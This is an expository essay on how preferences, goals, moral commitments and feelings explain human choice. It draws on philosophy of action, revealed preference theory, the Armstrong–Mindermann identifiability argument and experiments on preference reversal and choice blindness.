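# Preferences, Goals, Moral Commitments and Affect: Four Descriptions of What Drives Human Choice

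## One choice, four explanations

People explain choices mainly by what someone prefers, what they are trying to achieve, what they think is right, and how they feel. A preference is a ranking of one option above another. A goal is a state of affairs that a person has in mind and is trying to bring about or maintain, checking their progress against it. A moral commitment is a person's acceptance that they must, or must not, do something, whether or not they would otherwise like to. Affect is the general term for states that feel pleasant or unpleasant, including emotions and moods. Economists work mostly with preferences, and psychologists more with goals and feelings. In ordinary talk people don't separate the four, which usually does no harm because all four usually favour the same act.

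The following case is adapted from an experiment on people who knowingly choose an option they rank below another. Ana has promised to help a colleague move house on Saturday. The weather is good that morning, and a friend calls to invite her to a lake. Ana helps with the move.

Her friends might say that Ana preferred helping, that she was trying to get the colleague into the new flat by evening, that she thought she owed it because she had promised, or that she would have felt guilty at the lake. These could all be true, but they are different explanations because each implies something different about what Ana would have done had things been otherwise. In *Preferences and the Explanation of Social Behavior*, the sociologist Freese (2008) gives the example of someone who takes vanilla ice cream over chocolate "because she prefers vanilla". This implies that, in the same circumstances, she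 would have taken chocolate had she preferred it. It also excludes other explanations, such as that she likes chocolate better but the chocolate scoop had half melted.

Three changes to Ana's Saturday would help tell the explanations apart. In the first, the colleague calls at eight and sincerely releases her from the promise, but the furniture still has to be moved. In the second, a harmless pill removes any guilt she would feel at the lake. In the third, another friend who is just as strong is free all day to take her place. The table shows what Ana would do in each case if only one explanation were true of her.

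| Why Ana helps | The colleague releases her | A pill removes the guilt | Someone else is free to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers a day of moving to a day at the lake | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| She has the goal of getting the colleague moved | Helps | Helps | Goes to the lake |
| She thinks she owes it | Goes to the lake | Helps | Helps |
| She would feel guilty | Goes to the lake | Goes to the lake | Helps |

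Some of these entries rest on assumptions. In the table, "prefers" means that Ana likes a day of lifting boxes in company more than a day of swimming. Economists often mean a total preference, which includes everything she finds relevant to the choice, including the promise. On that reading, releasing her from the promise changes the options themselves, so her old ranking gives no information about the new pair. The wide reading fits almost anything Ana might do, so it rules out little until someone specifies what the ranking responds to. Freese makes a similar complaint, using the example of a student who takes a scholarship at Northwestern over one at Yale. "I prefer Northwestern" is a sufficient answer in one logical sense, but it leaves out what about the two universities made the difference.

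The entries for obligation depend on what Ana promised. If she promised that the colleague would have help, someone else can fulfill the promise, but not if she promised to come herself. Some people still feel guilty after being sincerely released from a promise, and if Ana is one of them, she helps anyway.

### Beliefs and desires

Philosophers of action usually begin with a simpler, two-part scheme. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the American philosopher Donald Davidson explained an intentional action as a bodily movement caused "in the right way" by a "pro-attitude", which is roughly a desire, and a belief about how to satisfy it. Ana wants her colleague in the new flat by evening and believes that turning up with her car will help, so she turns up with her car. She needs the desire to have a motive for helping, and the belief to see that bringing her car is a way to do it.

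Philosophers usually distinguish beliefs from desires by their "direction of fit": beliefs should match the world, whereas desires lead people to change the world to match what they want. Later philosophers coined the term, but the distinction goes back to an example in Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. If the man's basket does not match his list, he has made a mistake in what he did, and he cannot correct it by editing the list. If the basket does not match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record.

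In *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, Smith (1987) tried to replace the metaphor with a more exact account. Roughly, a belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person perceives that it is not so, while a desire that it be so tends to survive that perception and disposes the person to make it so. Suppose Ana believes the sofa is in the van, then sees it on the pavement. She stops believing it is in the van, but if she wants it there, she still wants it there and picks up one end to load it.

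Frost (2012) calls direction of fit "a hopeless idea", arguing that the metaphor wrongly suggests that the mind's theoretical and practical activities are mirror images of each other. *Pleasure and Desire*, an essay on a philosophy-of-mind blog, also rejects the idea, arguing that desires can be correct or incorrect just as beliefs can, because they represent how good or bad an option is for the creature that has them. On that view, Ana's longing for the lake could be inaccurate. Both objections concern the theory of what desires are, and even if they are right, noticing the sofa is still different from lifting it.

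Direction of fit is less useful for telling motives apart. It suits goals well but preferences only partly, since a person can prefer one lottery result to another without being able to bring either about. Guilt involves both a view of what one has done, which can be false, and an urge to make amends. "I owe him this" looks like a belief, yet it seems to make Ana leave the house, and philosophers have long disputed whether it could do so without an accompanying desire.

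Theorists disagree about what a desire is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) starts from the ordinary signs. Someone who desires tea tends to make some, finds the thought of it pleasant, keeps thinking about it, and takes tea to be a good idea. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. One difficulty for this theory is the tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and whose nerves then dispose him to serve that way, though he has no desire to double-fault. Another is that people have wishes no action could serve, such as the wish that a committee decide in their favour regardless of what they do. Rival theories treat pleasure, or the object's appearing good, as essential to desire. So "Ana wanted to help" could mean that she was set on getting the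 thing done, that the prospect pleased her, or that helping struck her as good. These are close to three of the explanations her friends gave.

The belief-desire model can accommodate all this because "pro-attitude" is such a broad term. Davidson used it for everything from an urge to a sense of duty. Philosophers have also grouped craving gin, preferring mangoes to peaches and having world conquest as one's goal under it, and they still dispute whether these are fundamentally one kind of state or many. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Smith adopts Davidson's term and restates the theory with it because hopes and wishes seem to share the direction of fit of desires without being desires. PhilPapers' *desire and motivation*, a short guide to the literature, likewise describes a technical use in which "desire" means any motivational state. In that sense Ana certainly acted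 on a desire, but this leaves open whether she was avoiding guilt or keeping her word.

### Causes, considerations and justifications

"Why did she do it?" can also ask for different sorts of answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates them with the case of Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has led him to believe her unfaithful. Three things need to be kept apart here:

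- What explains the killing is the fact that Othello believes she has been unfaithful.
- The consideration he acts on, his motivating reason, is her supposed infidelity. When he deliberates he thinks about Desdemona, and hardly at all about his own beliefs.
- A justifying reason, which philosophers usually call a normative reason, would be a fact that counts in favour of the act. Othello has none, since Desdemona is faithful (and infidelity would not justify murder anyway).

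If Ana's phone battery is flat, she can end up in a milder version of his position. Her colleague sends a message at seven to say that the move is off, but Ana never sees it and drives across town. Her belief that the colleague expects her explains the drive, but the consideration she acts on, that he expects her, is false. Nothing about the actual situation favours the trip. Philosophers disagree about whether what a person ought to do depends on all the facts or only on those available to her, and so about whether Ana still did what she ought to have done.

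In this strict usage, motivating reasons are the considerations a person responds to in having goals, desires and emotions. The goals, desires and emotions themselves motivate, but they are not motivating reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concedes that this restriction is partly a stipulation, but it helps distinguish two ways Ana's guilt could affect her choice. She might think, "I'd feel awful all day", and help to avoid that. Her own future feeling is then the consideration she acts on, and if someone offers her the pill, she has every reason to take it and go swimming. Or she might think only about the colleague alone with a wardrobe on the stairs, while a pang of guilt keeps that thought in front of her. Here the guilt is a cause and the colleague's trouble is her reason. This second Ana would refuse the pill because it would do nothing for the colleague. But if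 someone slipped it into her coffee, she might well go swimming, because guilt would no longer keep the colleague in her thoughts.

Davidson held that explaining an act by the agent's reason is a kind of causal explanation, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*. His main argument was that people often have several reasons for an act but act on only one of them, and something has to make that true. A man might hoover early because he will have no time later, and also know that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. He could have both reasons in mind and be moved only by the lack of time. On Davidson's view, the difference is that only the first reason caused him to hoover early. Many of Davidson's contemporaries had thought that reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a chapter on the history of the debate,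 Davidson was mainly responsible for overturning that consensus.

His phrase "in the right way" points to a difficulty that Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, lists as deviant causal chains. Suppose that Ana wants to be rid of the colleague's hideous lamp and believes that dropping it would destroy it. The thought unsettles her so much that her hands shake and she drops the lamp. A suitable desire and belief caused the fall, but she did not drop the lamp on purpose.

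But Davidson also identified the agent's reason with the mental states themselves, and most philosophers now reject this. In the best-known objection, Jonathan Dancy argues that it must be possible to act for a good reason, and that the things that count in favour of acting are nearly always facts about the world, such as that someone made a promise or that a wardrobe is heavy. One exception is when a man sees his doctor because he is convinced that the security services are following him, since he is acting on a fact about his own mind.

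### Five questions to put to each notion

"Desire" and "reason" are too broad to distinguish preferences, goals, moral commitments and feelings, so it helps to ask the same five questions about each.

1. What is it about? A preference concerns a pair of options, a goal a state of affairs, a moral commitment an act, and an emotion whatever the person feels it towards. The details matter even within one notion. Most philosophers treat the objects of preference as propositions, while economists commonly use bundles of goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) points to an ambiguity in the economists' practice: whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to keep warm or to build a shelter. In the same way, "the lake or the boxes" is a different pair from "the lake and a broken promise, or the boxes and a kept one".

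2. Does it rank? Preferring takes two items, whereas a person can desire one thing without comparing it with anything. As Freese notes, someone can desire both of two things and still prefer one, or desire neither and still prefer one. Ana might dread both the stairs and the cold water. Knowing that she has the goal of getting the colleague moved does not by itself reveal how much she would give up for it.

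3. Can it be completed? When the last box is in the flat, Ana has achieved her goal and has nothing further to do about it. Liking lakes better than boxes has no such end point. Moral commitments divide here: she can discharge this promise by Saturday evening, but there is no evening on which she finishes accepting that people should keep their promises. Guilt may fade, which is different from reaching an end that she was working towards.

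4. Will its holder exchange it for something else? Ana would perhaps give up the lake for fifty euros and break the promise for no sum. A refusal of that kind can have more than one source. Sometimes people cannot put two things on the same footing: asked whether they would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda, they may have no answer. Some philosophers hold that certain moral reasons "silence" competing ones instead of outweighing them, so that the fine weather would not count at all against a sufficiently serious duty. Neither is the same as setting a very high price.

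5. Must its holder endorse it? Ana can feel guilty and think the guilt baseless. People in a rage shout at a broken appliance while seeing nothing good in doing so. It is much harder to imagine her accepting that she must help while regarding that very acceptance as a mistake. Some philosophers hold that anyone who acts for a reason sees something to be said for the act. Warren Quinn's example, in an adapted form, is a person who turns on a radio out of a brute disposition, seeing nothing in it, and who therefore seems not to be acting for a reason at all.

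### "Value", and four purposes

People use the word "value" for all four of these things. An economist may use it for what Ana would pay for a day at the lake, and a friend who praises her values probably means her principles. People also use it for their long-term aims and for whatever they feel strongly about. Freese includes "values" in a list of sixteen terms that social scientists use for wants and closely related things, and observes that it is regularly used for basic moral wants. Some philosophers use "valuing" only for a lasting attitude that combines desire, feeling and judgement.

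Which description is best also depends on what someone needs it for. The colleague wondering on Friday night whether Ana will come wants a prediction, and her record of turning up may be all he needs. Explaining her choice takes more, because her tendency to turn up itself has causes, and Freese argues that anyone who keeps "preference" only for its predictive use can no longer cite it as a cause. Justifying her choice means asking what facts favoured it, regardless of what she was thinking. Whether the choice benefited her is a separate question, since she might have ranked helping above the lake, all things considered, and still had a worse day and a sore back as a result. Few philosophers think that satisfying just any preference makes a person better off, though a number defend more refined versions of the idea.

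## Preferences: rankings of options

Economists mostly work with total preferences, so Ana's ranking already reflects her promise. Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, identifies five assumptions about preferences in economists' practice, though textbooks usually present only the first two as axioms.

1. Completeness. For any two options, the person either prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.
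2. Transitivity. If she ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then she ranks x at least as high as z.
3. Context independence. Her ranking of x and y stays the same from one context to another and does not depend on what else is on offer.
4. Stability. Her ranking stays largely the same over the period in which economists are trying to explain or predict her choices.
5. Choice determination. She never knowingly chooses an option when she prefers another available one, and if she knows of an available option that she prefers to all the others, she chooses it.

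These five assumptions describe an idealised chooser. Real people violate each of them, and someone who violates all five still has preferences. For example, Ana may have no view about how two flats she has never seen compare. Sometimes thinking harder would lead her to only one possible ranking, and sometimes she could reach any of several, because nothing about her beforehand determines which.

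Transitivity fails for a coffee drinker who cannot taste a single grain of sugar. She is indifferent between a cup with no sugar and a cup with one grain, between one grain and two, and so on up to 999 grains, but she is not indifferent between the first cup and the last. Many economists nonetheless regard transitivity as a requirement of rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the best-known argument for it with a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any exchange she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with the stamp she started with and thirty cents less. The argument assumes that she will always pay something for the next exchange, however much she has already paid, but a real collector would presumably notice that she was paying to get her own stamp back.

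The third assumption seems to fail when manners affect a choice. A polite guest declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the basket, but takes it when there is also an orange. Economists can account for this by treating "an apple" and "the last piece of fruit" as different options, but it is unclear where to stop adding such distinctions. Whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on how much he ate at dinner, whether he is on a diet, and whether the second scoop is likely to drip on his suit. Hausman concludes that the axioms could hold strictly only for preferences between complete states of the world, which nobody can rank. He thinks the axioms are still a reasonable approximation in limited settings, such as choosing a car from a short list.

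The last assumption matters most for comparing preferences with other motives. If preferences determine choices once beliefs and constraints are given, they must reflect everything the person finds relevant, including moral commitments. Hausman (2011) writes in *Preferences, Decision Theory, and Consequentialism* that nothing competes with preferences in determining choices. That leaves no room for counter-preferential choice, which the economist Amartya Sen thought common. The assumption doesn't imply that people are selfish. Abigail can prefer that the Republicans win the Senate while convinced that the result won't affect her, or even that she would be better off if they lost.

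### What utility numbers record

When someone's preferences over a few options are complete and transitive, a utility function can represent them by giving higher numbers to the options she prefers. Suppose Ana, taking everything into account, ranks helping with the move above going to the lake, and going to the lake above staying in bed. Here are three utility functions for her.

| Option | First function | Second function | Third function |
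|---|---|---|---|
| Helping | 3 | 100 | −1 |
| The lake | 2 | 2 | −5 |
| Bed | 1 | 1.9 | −1,000 |

All three columns are correct, because each puts the options in the right order, which is all an ordinal utility function does. In the first column the lake is exactly halfway between the other two options, in the second it is barely better than bed, and in the third it is nearly as good as helping. These differences in spacing carry no information about Ana. Formally, a function u represents her preferences if u(x) is greater than u(y) exactly when she prefers x to y, so any transformation that keeps the order gives another function that represents them equally well. For example, cubing the first column gives 27, 8 and 1, which represent the same preferences.

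Measuring how much more Ana prefers one option to another requires more information than her ranking. The usual method, which Frank Ramsey pioneered and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined, uses lotteries. Suppose helping has a utility of 1 and bed has a utility of 0. Ana can choose the lake for certain, or a lottery that gives her helping with probability p and bed otherwise. If she is indifferent when p is 0.7, then the utility of the lake is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Differences in utility can now be compared, like differences in Celsius temperature, though the zero and the size of the unit are still arbitrary. This method also requires her preferences among lotteries to satisfy further axioms.

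Neither sort of number measures pleasure. Early economists used "utility" to mean something like pleasure, and explained a preference by the greater pleasure a person would get. Vilfredo Pareto objected that no one could accurately measure amounts of pleasure, and argued that social scientists should make do with the order of people's preferences. Economists since then have derived utility from preference. Saying that Ana "maximises utility" therefore means only that she goes as far up her ranking as she thinks she can.

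### Preference and desire

Preference relates two items, while desire needs only one. But philosophers and logicians have tried to define non-comparative notions such as "good" in terms of comparative ones such as "better", and vice versa, and the same can be tried with desire and preference.

Brogan proposed in 1919 that something is good if it is better than its negation. By analogy, Ana wants the rain to stop if she prefers its stopping to its not stopping. In 1966, Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa instead introduced a neutral point. On their account, a state of affairs is indifferent if it is neither better nor worse than its negation, and good if it is better than something indifferent. Some things are good under one definition but not the other.

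"Better" can also be defined in terms of "good". Johan van Benthem suggested in 1982 that x is better than y if x is good among the two and y is not. In another version, x is better if y is bad and x is not. Suppose Ana would love the soup and does not mind the salad. She prefers the soup on the first definition but has no preference on the second, because neither dish is bad. Sven Ove Hansson and Fenrong Liu later proposed that either condition is sufficient, which correctly implies that Ana prefers the soup. However, "good among the two" already involves a comparison, so this approach does little to reduce "better" to properties of single options.

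Whether preferences or likings are more basic may depend on whether one is asking about the theory or the person. Decision theorists usually start with preferences and construct utilities from them. John Pollock argued in *Thinking about Acting* (2006) that people's minds cannot work like that. If someone cares about 300 features that a situation may or may not have, there are 2^300 possible combinations, or roughly 10^90, and no brain could store a ranking of them all. It would be far easier to store how much one likes each feature and work out a preference when a choice comes up. Hausman would agree that no one has the full ranking, but if Pollock is right, Ana probably liked swimming before she preferred the lake to anything in particular.

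### Are preferences just choices?

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed rebuilding the theory of consumer behaviour from choices alone, without appealing to mental states. This became revealed preference theory. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) distinguishes three meanings of the name. One is a set of mathematical tools for deriving utility functions from records of choices. Another is the rule that economists should use only choices as evidence. The third, and most contested, is the claim that preferences, as economists use the term, are nothing more than patterns in choice.

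Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, gives a good reason to be tempted by the view that preferences are only patterns of choice. People choose out of habit, on impulse, from a sense of obligation, or after careful calculation, and psychologists disagree about how these processes work. Researchers have also applied decision theory fruitfully to rats and pigeons. On this view, economists can use the same model for all these cases without committing themselves to any psychological theory.

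False beliefs are a problem for this view because they can lead people to choose things they don't prefer. Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado. Anyone who concludes that she likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will wrongly expect her to do it again. In an example from Francesco Guala, Vincent and Tony have opposite preferences but both go to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Vesuvio but wrongly believes it is closed.

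Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, answers that economists should describe the options as the person sees them. Sam chose what she thought was avocado, and Tony never thought he was choosing between two open restaurants. Thoma calls this a limited mentalism because it takes account of beliefs about the options but still treats preference as choice. On Beck's account of the proposal, a description of the options has to fit what the person believes about them and include any feature she perceives whose presence or absence would change her choice.

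Hausman has two replies. First, if Thoma is right, Tony and Vincent made different choices even though they are sitting in the same restaurant, so an observer can no longer see what they chose. Second, working out what people believe usually depends on assumptions about what they want. Tony's walking past Vesuvio is evidence that he thinks it is closed, but only if he would rather eat there. Thoma can say that economists may take beliefs as given and leave others to discover them. That position is consistent, but it gives up Samuelson's hope of doing without mental states.

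Beck argues instead that a feature makes a difference to someone's choices because she cares about it, so deciding which features belong in the description already draws on information about her motives. This seems to me less damaging than Hausman's replies, and to show less than Beck needs, because an experimenter could vary the features one at a time and record which ones change the choice without knowing why they do.

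Games are harder for the choice-based view, because the players need preferences about outcomes that they never get to choose between. Suppose Ana can go home by train or accept a lift from her colleague, who would then decide whether to take the coast road or the motorway. Ana ranks the coast road first, the train second and the motorway last. She expects him to take the motorway, so she catches the train. Her choice depends on how she ranks the two roads, but she never gets to choose between them. Her prediction also depends on how her colleague ranks the roads, and because she catches the train, he doesn't make the choice that would reveal his ranking. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, took problems of this kind as a vivid reason to abandon the notion of revealed preference. Voting raises a similar problem, since voters care about who wins but can choose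 only how to vote.

The obvious repair is to count hypothetical choices, so that Ana prefers the coast road if she would choose it were she driving. Thoma's account must allow this, because if only actual choices counted, someone who had never faced a choice between bran flakes and toast would have no preference between them under one definition. Under another, she prefers toast if she never chooses bran flakes when both are available, so she would prefer each to the other. But Hausman points out that a hypothetical choice isn't a choice. Saying what Ana would choose if she believed she had the option attributes to her a disposition that depends on a belief, and he thinks such a disposition is already a mental preference.

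Another objection is that if preferring the vegetarian dish just is choosing it, the preference cannot have caused the choice and so cannot explain it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, rejects the view of explanation behind this objection and adopts one on which theories explain by unifying, roughly by bringing many separate facts under one pattern. Beck thinks this gives up too much. Suppose a woman drinks coffee on quiet days and tea before important meetings. An economist who has seen her only on quiet days could assign coffee a higher utility than tea on every occasion. This would accurately summarize the choices the economist has seen but would be wrong about what produces them, as will be clear when she drinks tea before her next important meeting.

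### Mental rankings, and preferences without a definition

Hausman holds that preferences are total subjective comparative evaluations. They are subjective because they rank the options as the person understands them. He uses "evaluation" to mean only a ranking that influences choice. The ranking may be a whim, and the person may abandon it as soon as she thinks about it.

Thoma uses the coffee drinker example to argue against him. People explain her choices by broad desires, such as liking the taste of coffee or wanting to keep calm before a meeting. The preferences in a decision theorist's model must be about much more specific options, such as having coffee on a morning when she has no meeting, is not late and has enough left for her flatmate. Thoma doubts that people usually form attitudes to anything so specific. On a quiet morning, the woman has coffee just because she likes it, without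 thinking about meetings.

Hausman replies that the axiom of context independence is an idealisation for everyone. A record of what someone drank on many days would not predict that she takes tea on a quiet morning when she has a sore throat. If whether she has a meeting matters to the question, an economist can add that to the description and leave out the rest. Thoma (2023), in *Reply to Hausman*, accepts that broad descriptions are often good enough, but sees no guarantee that the description that best fits someone's choices will also match anything in that person's mind. Thoma would rather find the pattern first and then ask which mental states best explain it. She thinks these will mostly be partial evaluations of particular features. This is a sensible order for research, but it leaves open whether the pattern itself should be called a "preference".

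Others doubt that economists must choose between defining preference as behaviour and defining it as a state of mind. Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, argues that they need no explicit definition, because the axioms and the way economists use them give the word the meaning it needs, much as "electron" gets its meaning from its role in physics. Angner also objects that total evaluations would require an implausible amount of mental work. Hausman replies that he never meant that people do this work. They do not have complete and transitive rankings, which is why the axioms are idealisations. But he insists that economists must say something about how preferences among actions depend on beliefs and on preferences among consequences, since otherwise they can say only that a person preferred what she chose.

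Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, treats preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have different causes in different choosers, just as a wine glass and a biscuit both break easily for different physical reasons. On this view, a committee can have preferences without having a mind. Hausman accepts this and now limits his mental account to human preferences. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, take a more mentalist view than Guala, holding that preferences and beliefs are real phenomena, on a par with the unobservable entities of physics.

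The choice-based view is the weakest of these for explaining what Ana did. Once it allows for false beliefs and hypothetical choices, it implies much the same inner dispositions in her as the other views do. It may still be all an economist needs to summarise the purchases of a million households, where no one is asking about any particular buyer.

### Behaviour that fits opposite preferences

Even a complete record of someone's behaviour in every possible situation isn't enough to determine her preferences, unless one already knows how she turns preferences into choices. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued this in 2018 in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. They split an explanation of behaviour into a utility function and a "planner", the rule an agent uses to turn its utility function into actions. Many different pairs produce the same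 behaviour. The table gives three such pairs for someone who chooses helping over the lake, helping over bed, and the lake over bed.

| Chooser | Helping | The lake | Bed | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 2 | 1 | 0 | Take the option with the highest number |
| Minimiser | −2 | −1 | 0 | Take the option with the lowest number |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | 0 | Help if possible, otherwise the lake, otherwise bed |

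A maximiser who always picks what she most wants, a minimiser who always picks what she least wants, and a chooser with no preferences at all can make exactly the same choices, so we cannot tell them apart by observing more of those choices. For any utility function U, the option with the highest value of U also has the lowest value of −U, so someone who maximises U and someone who minimises −U agree in every possible situation.

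Simplicity gives little reason to prefer the maximiser to the perverse explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate it, and by that measure the perverse explanations are almost as simple as any explanation can be. Turning the maximiser into the minimiser takes only two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann also argued that the explanation people would regard as correct is probably more complicated than the perverse ones, because it has to separate what a person wants from her particular habits, biases and mistakes, which a bare list of her behaviour does not need to do.

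This argument need not trouble a revealed preference theorist. If a preference is a pattern of choice, the three choosers have the same preferences, and the numbers are only a way of representing them. The argument matters to anyone who thinks people sometimes fail to choose what they prefer. Someone who keeps losing at draughts to her six-year-old may be a poor player trying to win or a good player trying to lose, and her moves might be the same in either case. Hausman's fifth axiom would rule out the minimiser, but it is an idealisation, and we would still need to know how far a given person departs from it. The draughts player's laughter afterwards, or what she tells a friend, would help if we assume that she is sincere and that people tend to laugh when they are pleased. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that some assumptions of this sort are unavoidable and that observation alone cannot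 supply them.

Later results are more encouraging, but they assume that the planner is fixed. In *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch assumed an agent that usually takes better options but randomises in a known way. They proved that observing such an agent in sufficiently different environments, or with different degrees of patience, can determine its utilities up to an added constant. This is consistent with the earlier argument, because their assumption rules out the minimiser.

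Economists have a related problem with bets, because different combinations of beliefs and values can explain the same choice. Suppose a farmer would rather win ten euros if it rains tomorrow than win ten euros if it stays dry. He may think the chance of rain is 60 per cent and value the money equally in either case. Or he may think the chances are even but value the money 1.5 times as much when it rains, perhaps because he cannot work that day. Either way, the bet on rain is worth 1.5 times as much to him as the bet on dry weather. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* concludes that any complete solution to this problem needs preferences that extend beyond choices. Salonia's *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences* gives a positive result for people whose beliefs directly affect how well off they are, such as patients who avoid a test because they would rather not know. If such people satisfy certain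 axioms, their choices among menus of later options identify their preferences, their beliefs and how those beliefs change.

### Do preferences exist before anyone asks?

All of this assumes that people already have preferences before they are asked. Psychologists have long had evidence that people sometimes form a preference only when they have to answer a question, and that the answer depends on how the question is asked.

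In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. In each pair, the P-bet gave a high probability of a modest win and the $-bet gave a low probability of a large one. People chose between the two bets and, separately, named the lowest price at which they would sell each. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants (73 per cent) put a higher price on the $-bet in every pair in which they had chosen the P-bet. It was much rarer for people to choose the $-bet but put a higher price on the P-bet.

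The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected the psychologists had made a mistake. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they listed possible flaws, including the lack of real money, and designed experiments to remove them. Here is one of their pairs of bets.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Win | Chance of losing | Loss | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
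| P-bet | 35/36 | $4.00 | 1/36 | $1.00 | $3.86 |
| $-bet | 11/36 | $16.00 | 25/36 | $1.50 | $3.85 |

When no money was at stake, people who had chosen the P-bet put a higher price on the $-bet 56 per cent of the time. With real money at stake, the figure rose to 70 per cent. People who chose the $-bet with money at stake put a higher price on the P-bet only 13 per cent of the time. Carelessness is therefore a poor explanation, since it should have produced errors in both directions.

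Economists found this disturbing. Suppose someone chooses the P-bet over the $-bet, but would sell the P-bet for $4 and the $-bet for $6. If these prices reflect what the bets are worth to her, she is indifferent between the P-bet and $4, and between the $-bet and $6. She prefers $6 to $4, so by transitivity she should prefer the $-bet, but she chose the P-bet. Either her preferences are intransitive or choosing and pricing do not measure the same thing.

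Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman compared these explanations in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990). They also asked people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum of cash, to check the stated prices against choices. About a tenth of the reversals came from circular preferences. Around two thirds came from people pricing the $-bet higher than cash sums they would choose over it. A likely reason is that a price is an amount of money, so being asked for one draws attention to the $16. On this account, a person's choices may be consistent with one another, and so may her prices, even though no single ranking lies behind both.

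People can fail to notice that they have been given an option they rejected, and may even explain why they chose it. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported this effect, called choice blindness, in 2005 in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but on some trials he used sleight of hand to give them the rejected face instead. Participants noticed only 13 per cent of these switches at the time, and no more than 26 per cent even counting people who later claimed to have suspected something. Many gave reasons that could apply only to the face in their hand, such as her earrings, when the woman they had picked wore none.

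This doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. Someone might really have found one face more attractive, forgotten within seconds which it was, and then made up a plausible reason. Better evidence that preferences are constructed comes from *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), in which Johansson, Hall and colleagues let people choose again between the same faces. People who had accepted a switched photograph became more likely to pick the face they had originally rejected. Believing they had chosen it was apparently enough to make them like it more.

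Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tried a similar trick with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They asked 160 people to rate their agreement with moral statements on a paper form that secretly reversed two of the statements when they turned the page. Someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor e-mail on a large scale might then see a form showing she had agreed that they should. When asked to explain their answers, 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one reversed statement, and 53 per cent argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. It would be rash to extend these figures to moral commitments in general, because an opinion about surveillance given to a stranger is much weaker than a promise someone is prepared to spend her Saturday keeping.

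According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some authors conclude that people construct their total preferences when asked for them, under the influence of the setting and the wording. Robert Nozick made the related suggestion that reasons do not come with fixed weights, and that part of deciding is giving them weights. If so, a person asked to choose between two bets and a person asked to price them could both answer honestly without reporting a ranking that existed before they were asked.

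Although his own experiment had suggested otherwise, Plott proposed in 1996 that people do have stable preferences but need practice and feedback to find out what they are. He called this the "discovered preference hypothesis". Bets with odds of 11 in 36 are unfamiliar, and most people never have to price one. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu had already found that reversals largely disappeared after a few rounds in which the experimenters traded against people's inconsistent answers and took their money, much as the dealer did with the stamp collector. In a study of sports-card traders, John List found that experienced traders were less prone than novices to overvalue an item just because they already owned it.

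The reply is most convincing for things people buy repeatedly and can judge for themselves. Someone who has drunk the same two brands of coffee for years does not need to work out which she prefers when a researcher asks. But Hall, Johansson and colleagues also found choice blindness in a Swedish supermarket, where they let shoppers taste two jams or smell two teas, then gave them the one they liked less when they went to try their favourite again. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Jam is a familiar product, although the shoppers may not have tasted these particular jams before.

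People may also become consistent with practice even if they had no preference to begin with. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various goods for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with high numbers named considerably higher amounts, yet nearly everyone would pay sensibly more for a better version of the same good. Later experiments found much weaker effects, so the size of the result is doubtful. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found a similar influence in repeated experimental markets, where people's bids moved towards the prices they had seen in earlier rounds. If practice only uncovered what people already preferred, prices set by others should not have affected their bids.

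## Goals: states a person is trying to bring about

Ana can rank helping her colleague move above going to the lake without thinking about trolleys, parking or the lift in his building. Once she has the goal of getting him into the new flat by evening, she has to think about all of them. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2025) distinguishes a goal from the actions that serve it and from its utility, which is how much reaching it is worth.

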